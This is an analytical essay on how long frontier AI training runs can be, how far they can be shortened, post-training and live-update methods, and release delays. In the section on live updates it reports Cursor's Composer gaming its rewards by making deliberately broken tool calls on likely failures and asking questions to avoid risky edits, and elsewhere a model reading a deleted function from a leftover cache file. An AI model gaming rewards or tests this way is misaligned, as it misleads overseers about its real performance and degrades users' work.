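The main objection to the formula is that developers don't seem to make decisions this way. In data on 95 training runs up to about 2023, the average run used GPUs that were two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Longer runs got far more computation per dollar than shorter ones, even among the largest runs, so most developers could apparently have done better by training for longer. Runs within a given year also showed little sign of the expected trade-off between length and good hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for developers to plan around.

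Two of the assumptions about hardware are also doubtful. New chips arrive every year or two, so a company that delays a run by three months will often buy the same chips. The formula also charges the full price of the chips to a single run, although the company can use them for the next model or rent them out. If chips keep their value, it costs much less to train briefly on a very large number of them just before the deadline.

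Even if the formula is wrong about how developers decide, it can still be roughly right about the upper limit, because most of what it leaves out makes runs shorter. Reusing chips shortens runs, and so does uncertainty, since a company that can't foresee next year's methods has good reason not to commit itself for a year. Commercial pressure also shortens them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI post-trained a smaller model partly because another multi-month pre-training run would have taken too long with rivals so close. Whether or not a company knows the formula, if it trains a model for three years, its competitors will release better ones before it has finished.

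The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which is consistent with an 8.6-month limit. This isn't strong support, since almost any theory in which companies dislike waiting would predict the same. But the objection mainly weakens the claim that developers optimize computation per dollar, and the limit doesn't depend on that claim.

### Training runs under automated research

If AI systems did most of the research, g_S would rise and g_H would stay roughly the same, at least at first. The table below applies Epoch's formula to faster software progress. The speeds are hypothetical, and the run lengths are not Epoch's estimates. The middle column starts from the 2025 figure of 3 times a year, and the right-hand column from the later best guess of 10 times a year.

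| Speed of software progress | Best run if software now improves 3 times a year | Best run if software now improves 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 8.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 times as fast | 3.3 months | 51 days |
| 10 times as fast | 32 days | 16 days |
| 30 times as fast | 11 days | 5 days |

As software improves faster, it soon accounts for most of the result. When it improves ten times as fast as in the middle column, the result is 32 days. Leaving out hardware raises this to 33 days, and allowing for growing budgets and chips added mid-run lowers it to 31.

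So training runs would also get shorter as research sped up. The hypothetical company described at the start had a four-month training run, and making research ten times as fast cut the interval between its models from 12 months to 4.8. If it also cut training to 32 days, the interval would fall to about 1.9 months. Its two months of testing would then last longer than the interval, so testers would have to start on each model before finishing the previous one. If the company kept its four-month runs, it would get only about a quarter of the effective compute per dollar that a 32-day run would deliver by the same date.

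Each of these shorter runs would be a modest step, however, because a company that trained models one after another at the best length would gain only a factor of 2.7 in effective compute per dollar each time. At ten times today's speed, the interval between generations would be about a month if a generation means a new pre-training run, or about two and a half months if it means a tenfold increase in effective compute per dollar.

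On the same cluster, a 32-day run also performs only an eighth as many operations as an 8.6-month run. To match the longer run, the company would need eight times as many chips working efficiently on one model, and there are physical limits to how many chips it can spread a run across.

### Which assumption would fail first

The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that the company settles the recipe at the start and that it works toward a fixed deadline. Steady progress is the least realistic assumption, because hardware already improves in jumps. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar grew by only about 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced earlier ones. If software improves threefold each year, the best training run would last 10.4 months at the slow hardware rate and 6.7 months at the fast one.

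Software progress may have jumped too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on how well 13 of its pre-trained models predict a fixed sample of the company's own codebase. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so software progress may not have become seven times as fast. But constant growth describes the past year poorly, and it would be even less accurate under automated research.

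A sudden acceleration in software progress would leave companies partway through training runs that were now too long. Suppose a company starts an 8.6-month run at today's pace of progress, and a month later the pace increases tenfold and stays there. A rival with the same budget that starts 32 days before the first company's run is due to end would end up with about 60 times as much effective compute. The first company should abandon its run and start again later. This example assumes that the faster pace lasts for more than half a year, which is a lot to assume. A full year at that pace would make software about 59,000 times as efficient (3^10), and diminishing returns might well set in before then. Davidson has examined whether having to retrain from scratch would itself slow such an acceleration.

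The fixed recipe would probably be the next reason to stop applying, because a company can change the data halfway through a run, even though it can't easily change the model's architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the gain.

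Suppose that the same split holds at the frontier, and that a company always switches to the newest data, which helps only the training that comes after the switch. If g_D is the part of software progress that comes from data and g_M the part that comes from models, the best run length becomes

L = ln(1 + g_D / (g_M + g_H)) / g_D

That is about 12 months at the 2025 rates, compared with 8.6 months when the recipe is completely fixed. At ten times the speed, it is 52 days, compared with 32. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the split could be quite different for frontier models.

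Software gains that grow with scale would also favor longer runs. Epoch AI cites experiments in which switching from an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to a modern transformer cut the computation needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of software progress works like this, a short run with little computation gets only part of the benefit of newer methods.

The fixed deadline is the easiest assumption to defend. Real companies can often wait a few more weeks for a better model, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that many developers start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the company with the most computation behind its new model will tend to be one whose run was close to the best length. This argument depends on competition, because a company with a long lead could train for longer without being overtaken. Automated research would give even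 that company a reason to finish sooner, because only a finished model can start working on its successor. The formula counts only the effective compute reached by the deadline, not the benefit of this earlier help, so in this respect it overestimates the best run length.

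## How far a training run can be shortened

Adding chips may not be enough to cut a training run to a day, because some parts of training have to happen one after another, and bigger clusters lose more time to moving data and recovering from breakdowns.

### Sequential updates and the critical batch size

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on that batch. The next step starts from the new weights, so steps have to run one after another. But extra chips can process a bigger batch in the same time, and doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to get through the data.

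The benefit runs out because each batch only gives an estimate of the best change. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and more examples improve it a lot. Once the estimate is accurate, more examples add almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a formula equivalent to these two:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

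data = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

B is the batch size, S_min is the fewest steps that could reach a given performance, and E_min is the least data that could reach it. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Twice critical | 1.5 | 3 |
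| Four times critical | 1.25 | 5 |

At the critical batch size, doubling it (and the number of chips) cuts the number of steps by only a quarter and raises total computation by half.

McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the updates. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that this method's estimates were several orders of magnitude too low for two language models. They measured the critical batch size directly by continuing training from saved copies of the models with different batch sizes and finding the largest batch that didn't hurt training. It started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens (words or parts of words) for both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training, they matched the smaller model's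 original result with 43 percent fewer steps.

Longer runs seem to tolerate bigger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier experiments that puts the critical size at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 20 trillion training tokens, that would be about 41 million tokens, although this extrapolates far beyond the runs in that paper. Even at the critical size, the number of steps grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every tenfold increase in data. Some developers already use larger batches. Arcee trained a model on 17 trillion tokens and raised the batch to 134 million tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That batch may exceed the critical size, since a developer may accept some waste to finish sooner.

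A shortage of new text could push batch sizes back down. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained small models repeatedly on the same data and found that the best batch for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was only about 0.26 million tokens, probably because the noisy updates from small batches keep the model from memorizing the data. An extrapolation to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens, which Min calls illustrative, gives 340 million steps, or 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. In Min's experiments, bigger batches and fewer repetitions worked better under a tight deadline, but the resulting model would be somewhat worse than one trained without the deadline.

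### Data movement and latency

A company that can't enlarge the batch can split the model across more chips by giving each chip some of the layers or a slice of each layer. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how much this exchange slows training.

An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to use each number many times, which requires matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger. Splitting the work more finely makes the matrices smaller, until the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The network between chips creates a similar bottleneck.

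Latency, the minimum time an operation takes however small it is, is harder to get around. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its associated communication. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in sequence for every training step, two per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds no matter how many chips are used.

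For a three-month run on H100s, utilization (the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training) is estimated to start falling seriously at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and latency is estimated to rule out runs above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Both limits shrink with the square of the run's length, because halving the time halves the size of the model that fits, and a model half the size needs only half the data. At the baseline batch size of 4 million tokens, the shortest efficient run is about 6 days for 10^26 FLOP, 20 days for 10^27 and 65 days for 10^28. A batch four times as large would cut each of these times to a quarter. The limits are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude in FLOP, which means a factor of 3 to 10 in days.

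### Halving the length of one run

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilization, so a 100-day run needs 35,000 chips. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the run has 5 million steps of 1.7 seconds each.

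To finish in 50 days with the same total FLOP, the company could double the batch to 8 million tokens and use 69,000 chips. The run would have half as many steps, each still taking 1.7 seconds. Each chip would do the same work per step, so utilization would barely change. The batch is probably still well below the critical size, so the model should be about as good.

Or it could keep the batch at 4 million tokens and finish each step in half the time. This also works at first, but each chip gets a smaller piece of every step, and eventually utilization drops:

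| Length of run | Time per step | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.7 seconds | 35,000 | 40% |
| 50 days | 0.86 seconds | 69,000 | 40% |
| 7 days | 0.12 seconds | 620,000 | 32% |
| 1 day | 0.017 seconds | 8 to 11 million | 12 to 17% |
| 5 hours | 0.0036 seconds | Latency limit | Very low |

The one-day row uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule of thumb that utilization falls with the third or fourth root of the number of chips once data movement is the bottleneck. By that rule, eight times as many chips make a run 4 to 4.8 times as fast. Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model shows a slightly smaller speedup of 3.75 times, which splitting the model more finely does not improve.

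With a batch of 16 million tokens, a one-day run would need 5 to 6 million chips, and the latency limit would fall to 75 minutes. Physics would therefore allow a one-day run of this size, but no developer is known to have a nearly large enough cluster. Min cites figures of 32,000 GPUs for Meta's Llama 4 and about 100,000 for xAI's Grok 3, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000. On 100,000 of the chips in this example, the run would take 35 days and leave none of them free for research experiments. Chip supply is therefore the tighter limit today, but a run with ten or a hundred times as many FLOP would come much closer to the limits on data movement.

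### Failures and multiple sites

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model leaves out hardware failures. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults.

At the same failure rate per chip, the 100-day run above and the 50-day run would each have about 1,600 interruptions, because the shorter run uses twice as many chips for half as long. If each interruption stops the whole cluster for 10 minutes, either run loses about 11 days. The lost time doesn't shrink as the run gets shorter, so it takes up a growing share of the total. A week of training on 620,000 chips would come with about two weeks of downtime.

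Better software can prevent most of this loss. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a system that keeps training on the remaining chips when a group of them fails. An interruption then lasts tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when training has to wait for replacement machines. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues also built fault tolerance into the training software they used on thousands of the Aurora supercomputer's processors (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, 2026).

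A company that can't fit or power enough chips in one place could use several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centers, so this already works for frontier models. In the simplest arrangement, each site processes part of every batch and the sites combine their updates after each step. For the trillion-parameter model, with two bytes per parameter and two sites, each site would have to send 2 terabytes every 1.7 seconds, or about 9 terabits per second. Halving the run's length without enlarging the batch would double the required data rate.

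Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the traffic between sites by letting each site take many steps before synchronizing. Min tried DiLoCo for another purpose, to combine the benefits of small batches with the speed of large ones, and didn't get clear or consistent improvements. Even when training across several sites works well, it mainly gives a company access to more chips and doesn't remove the limit on useful batch size.

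### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt a task before its attempt can be graded. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, points out that this takes a lot of computing power because the model generates many answers to each question. More chips allow more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes just as long. At 100 tokens per second, a model needs almost three hours to write a million tokens, and it may also have to wait for programs to run.

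If every update waits for a new round of attempts, the time adds up quickly. Developers can instead update the model while longer attempts are still running, which makes the training asynchronous. The drawback is that some of the data then comes from an older version of the model. Taylor and Taylor (2026), two founders of the company General Reasoning, say in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* that, in their experience, a lag of up to eight updates is acceptable. The next table applies that figure to a hypothetical run of 500 updates and ignores the time the updates themselves take.

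| Length of one attempt | Waiting for every attempt | Eight updates per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.5 days | 10 hours |
| 8 hours | 167 days | 21 days |
| 1 week | 9.6 years | 14 months |

Overlapping makes eight-hour tasks practical, but not week-long ones. Taylor and Taylor also expect training to stall if attempts take weeks. They propose using a critic, a second model that estimates how well an unfinished attempt is going, so that training can continue before the final result is known. Errors in the critic's estimates can teach the model being trained the wrong things.

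### Why longer tasks have not visibly slowed progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), an essay contest, why AI progress seemed as fast as ever when some people had expected it to slow. They had expected this because reinforcement learning was moving to longer tasks, where a model might have to do days of work to earn a single grade. Developers had also increased the computation for reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o3, and they couldn't immediately do that again.

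People expected a slowdown because a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens, counting input and output, on each task in one of its test suites. Training on tasks of that length could yield far less information per token.

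The software engineer Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, offers three answers to Patel's question. First, developers may be getting much more out of the same chips, mostly by fixing mistakes. Goedecke retells a story that GPT-4's initial training run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the job. Second, people are bad at judging intelligence close to or above their own, so progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. Third, usefulness depends on more than intelligence. A model that is more persistent or more familiar with its tools can finish longer tasks, and developers may be able to teach these traits with few resources.

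The first and third answers seem stronger than the second. METR's time horizon is based on completed tasks, so poor human judgment of intelligence can't easily explain its rapid growth. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, but notes that there is little data on how it scales. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* explains why small improvements can have large effects. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.5 percent, that rises to 138 steps.

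These answers explain how models could keep improving even when feedback is slow, but they don't shorten an eight-hour attempt. If progress so far has come mostly from training on shorter tasks, waiting for long attempts to finish could still become a problem later.

### What software can change

Better training methods could relax the limit on sequential steps the most. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. They assume the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training computation. If it grew with roughly the cube root, as DeepSeek researchers found, the limit for an efficient three-month run would rise from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic. The formula with D^0.47 gives roughly the fourth root if developers increase data and model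 size together.

The training algorithm also affects how far a run can be shortened. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon algorithm needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than the standard AdamW, and that this advantage lasts or grows as batches get bigger. According to *Turbo-Muon* (2025), Muon also has a larger critical batch size. Arcee used Muon to train the model with the 134-million-token batch. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, although the D^0.47 formula puts the critical size at 1.2 million. Using wider models with fewer layers would also shorten runs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 61 layers. At the same latency per layer, its steps could be 39 percent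 shorter than those of a 100-layer model.

Latency is mostly a hardware problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's may allow at most a tenfold reduction, because communication between chips would then take only several times as long as a chip's access to its own memory. A tenfold reduction in latency would make the shortest possible run ten times shorter. Software can't make more chips or stop them from breaking, but it can reduce the time lost to each failure.

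Some reinforcement learning tasks also take a fixed amount of time in the real world, such as running an experiment that lasts a day. A developer can use a critic's estimate of the result or replace the experiment with a faster simulation, but the model may then learn to exploit errors in the critic or the simulation instead of doing good research.

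## Improving a model without training a new one from scratch

The limits on pre-training matter less if a company can keep improving a model it already has. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and post-training alone drove the gains over those 18 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* dates the next new base model, GPT-5.5, to April 2026. If that is right, the gap between OpenAI's new base models was 420 days (GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5) and then 133 days (GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra).

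Better models arrived sooner than that. OpenAI's models improved by 8 ECI points in the eight months between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro without a new base model, though part of the gain came from using more computation on each answer.

### How much of the progress and computation is post-training

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. The training methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more valuable. In Epoch's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance. This tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

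The saving explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which should have produced an even better model. According to Epoch, OpenAI was short of time, computing power for experiments and good post-training data. Reinforcement learning experiments take longer and cost more with a bigger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

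Epoch expected that developers would soon be unable to keep scaling post-training this quickly without greatly increasing their total training compute. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a company that started with post-training at 1 percent of its pre-training compute would use equal amounts for both after eight months, and the next tenfold increase would multiply its total training compute by more than five. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far.

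Published figures show that post-training's share of training compute has grown quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or 0.2 percent. That is about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put post-training at more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training. xAI says it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

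The highest figure comes from Cursor, a coding software company whose Composer models start from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That share includes continued pre-training, so the share for post-training alone is lower.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of cluster time than of training FLOP. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their theoretical speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of FLOP takes twice as many chip hours in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

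### Five ways to improve an existing model

The times in this table are rough and leave out the research behind each method.

| Method | Time to apply | What it improves | Where the gains run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Hours to months, depending on the tasks | Reasoning, coding, tool use | Weak base model, too few suitable tasks |
| Continued pre-training | Days to weeks | Knowledge of a field, handling of long texts | Small compared with the original run |
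| Distillation | Days to weeks once a teacher exists | Skills that a slower or specialized model already has | The teacher's level |
| Tools and prompting | No training | Completion of long tasks | Each obstacle disappears only once |
| Cheaper inference | Hours to weeks | Cost and speed | Limits of the hardware |

Reinforcement learning has produced the largest gains, but it works better when the base model is better. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where small models take little compute to train and software can check every move. They pre-trained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions. Models that predicted human games better also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement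 learning, and models with more pre-training improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. The best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew, from 5 to 32 percent for one small model.

It is less clear how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the base model's abilities. In the chess experiments, it made a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do, although on hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that they had almost never tried before. But with Cursor's Composer 2, both the average attempt and the best of several attempts kept improving, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).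 So, at least in coding, reinforcement learning is not strictly limited to what the base model can already do.

A shortage of hard tasks can also stop progress, because a model learns little from problems it always solves. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor created harder ones during the run and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 sometimes took shortcuts, in one case working out the format of a leftover cache file and reading a deleted function's signature from it.

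Continued pre-training trains an existing base model on more text. Cursor used it to improve Kimi K2.5's knowledge of code before starting reinforcement learning. When Cursor tested three amounts of continued pre-training on a smaller model, the versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards after identical reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training an earlier base model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the 14.8 trillion used for V3. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, this would take three and a half days on 2,048 GPUs, although the long texts used in this stage probably made it slower. V3.2 still trailed the best closed models in general knowledge, which DeepSeek attributed to its smaller total training compute. DeepSeek planned to scale up pre-training in response.

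A model can learn by distillation from a version of itself that is no bigger but thinks for longer, has a hint or has specialized in one field. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding from one base model, then used their answers to train a general model. The general model was only slightly worse than each specialist, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the general model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. Companies can train specialists at the same time, so adding another field needs more chips but not necessarily more time.

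Cursor used hints in a similar way. When Composer 2.5 called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor added a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to act as if it had seen the reminder. This kind of training stops helping once the model behaves as well without the hint as with it.

Better tools and prompting can improve a model without changing its weights. DeepSeek raised V3.2's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 51.4 to 67.6 by deleting the history of tool calls whenever the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, was 80 percent full. Before this change, more than a fifth of the tasks had overflowed the window. Most of the gain probably came from preventing that overflow, so a second change of this kind would help less.

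Cheaper inference lets a company run more copies of a model or let each copy think for longer, which also speeds up reinforcement learning. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, argues that inference optimizations always have a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100 percent busy and a stored number can't take up less than one bit. Its guess is that engineers might make a careless early implementation 20 times as efficient, but a mature one only about 3 times. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, as Epoch AI points out, so a more capable model may cost more per task even as the price of any fixed capability falls.

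### Updates from live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the clearest account of a model that learns from its users within hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

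The measured gains are small. In tests on users of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Composer 2.5 brought larger gains. It followed Composer 2 by about two months, used the same Kimi base and scored 63.2 percent on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 52.2 percent for Composer 2.

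Live rewards are also easy to exploit. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards, but a company that releases new weights several times a day has only hours to catch such behavior before users encounter it.

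A five-hour interval may also be hard to sustain. Users now respond to a suggested edit within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours or more before anyone judges the result.

### Whether fast updating removes the retraining delay

If a company can improve its model every few hours, it may seem that automated research would never have to wait for a training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for this possibility. It says that better post-training and cheaper inference could potentially make a very fast takeoff possible without retraining, though its model leaves them out. The argument depends on four premises:

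- Most software progress can reach a model that already exists.
- Each update takes hours or days.
- The gains keep adding up over many updates.
- The updates make the model better at AI research.

There is good evidence that at least some important software progress can be applied to existing models. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks, the gain from reasoning models was as large as the gain from the transformer, and developers could turn base models they already had into reasoning models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. If so, most other progress came from data, post-training and engineering, much of which doesn't require new weights. But the post's author admits to having no experience training language models.

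New architectures are harder to carry over to an existing model, though some parts can be. DeepSeek did this in V3.2 with attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. It changed attention so that each token draws on only 2,048 selected earlier tokens. For the last token in a text of 128,000, that is about a sixtieth of the usual number. The modified model performed about as well as its predecessor and was much cheaper to run on long texts. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) describes a lighter method that trains only the added parts, so it took 12 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. Cursor also added layers to Kimi K2.5 that predict several tokens at once.

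All three changes make models faster or cheaper to run. None of them shows that old weights can become as good as weights trained from the start with a better method. Continued training can apply a better method only to the remaining computation. The next table assumes that a new recipe is ten times as efficient as the existing model's, and that effective compute from the old and new training adds up. It gives the computation needed for a better model as a share of the original run. The last column assumes that only improvements in data carry over, and that these account for two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, as in Patel and Han's small models.

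| Effective compute, relative to the old model | New model from scratch | Old weights, whole recipe carries over | Old weights, only data gains carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 times | 50% | 40% | 86% |
| 10 times | 100% | 90% | 194% |

Reusing the old weights saves only a tenth of the computation for a tenfold step, even if the whole training recipe carries over. If only the gains from data carry over, training from scratch takes less computation for any step larger than about 1.9-fold. Continued pre-training is therefore better for small, frequent improvements, and retraining for large ones. This calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which can improve an existing model a lot.

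Updates to Composer take hours or days, but reinforcement learning on tasks that last eight hours could take weeks, even with overlapping updates.

The premise that gains keep adding up is the weakest, because companies that relied on old bases have gone back to training new ones. OpenAI trained a new base for GPT-5.5, and Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Composer 2.5 shows why both approaches survive. It scored 69.3 percent on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0, well below GPT-5.5's 82.7 percent, but slightly beat GPT-5.5 on another test. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in independent tests, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

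There is little direct evidence on whether live updates make a model better at AI research. Cursor's rewards reflect whether programmers like the result, which is related to research skill but not the same. An AI company could reward its model for successful experiments instead, but would have to wait for the experiments to finish.

Fast updating can therefore remove part of the retraining delay, but probably not all of it. A company can also improve its current model while training the successor, so that research speeds up during the wait.

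### Measuring the interval when weights keep changing

If a model changes every few hours, as Composer can and as the fictional Agent-2 does in AI 2027, the time between versions is almost useless as a measure of progress. At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, a five-hour update would add 0.008 points, far too little to measure. An 8-point generation would take about 1,000 updates.

The time taken to gain a fixed amount of capability is still a usable measure. A tester can run the same benchmarks on monthly copies of the model, fit a line through the scores and divide 8 points by the slope to get the time per 8-point gain. Using many copies reduces the effect of error in any one score. The measure also works for ordinary releases. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5. The first 8 points, up to GPT-5.5, took 259 days, and the next 8 took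 133. An error of two or three points in GPT-5.5's score would change that comparison considerably.

Which interval to use depends on the question. The doubling time of METR's time horizon shows how quickly models become able to do longer tasks, and the time between new pre-training runs shows how often a company replaces its base model.

For safety, the most relevant measure may be how much capability a model gains between full evaluations. At the recent rate, a company that tests every six months would see a gain of 7 ECI points between tests. If progress were ten times as fast, the company would have to test every 18 days to keep that gain the same.

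## From the end of training to internal use and public release

Weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement, according to Epoch AI. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. These delays affect when the public sees each generation, but have much less effect on how soon the next one arrives, because researchers can use a model to help build its successor as soon as they have access to it.

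### Three measures of delay

Three periods are easy to confuse:

- The delay before internal use runs from the end of training to the first use of the model by the company's staff.
- The head start runs from first internal use to public release.
- The release lag runs from the end of training to public release.

So

release lag = delay before internal use + head start

The delay before internal use can be negative, because staff can start using a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, before training ends. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic then adjusted the training several times because of problems that came up in use, and announced the model on April 7. It has not published the date training ended. If training ended on March 24, for example, the delay before internal use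 was minus 28 days, the head start was 42 days and the release lag was 14 days, counting the announcement as the release.

"The end of training" can mean the end of pre-training or the end of post-training. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so people often give GPT-4 a release lag of seven months. Part of that time went into post-training, so the lag from the end of post-training was shorter by an unknown amount.

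### From a trained model to a product

Between pre-training and release, the developer post-trains the model, tests snapshots, fixes the problems it finds and tests again. Slow tests can start before the model is finished. For Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, experts spent many hours trying to get help with biological and chemical weapons from an earlier snapshot. That snapshot lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Starting early saves time, but the experts tested a slightly different model from the one Anthropic released. Anthropic expected the two to have similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

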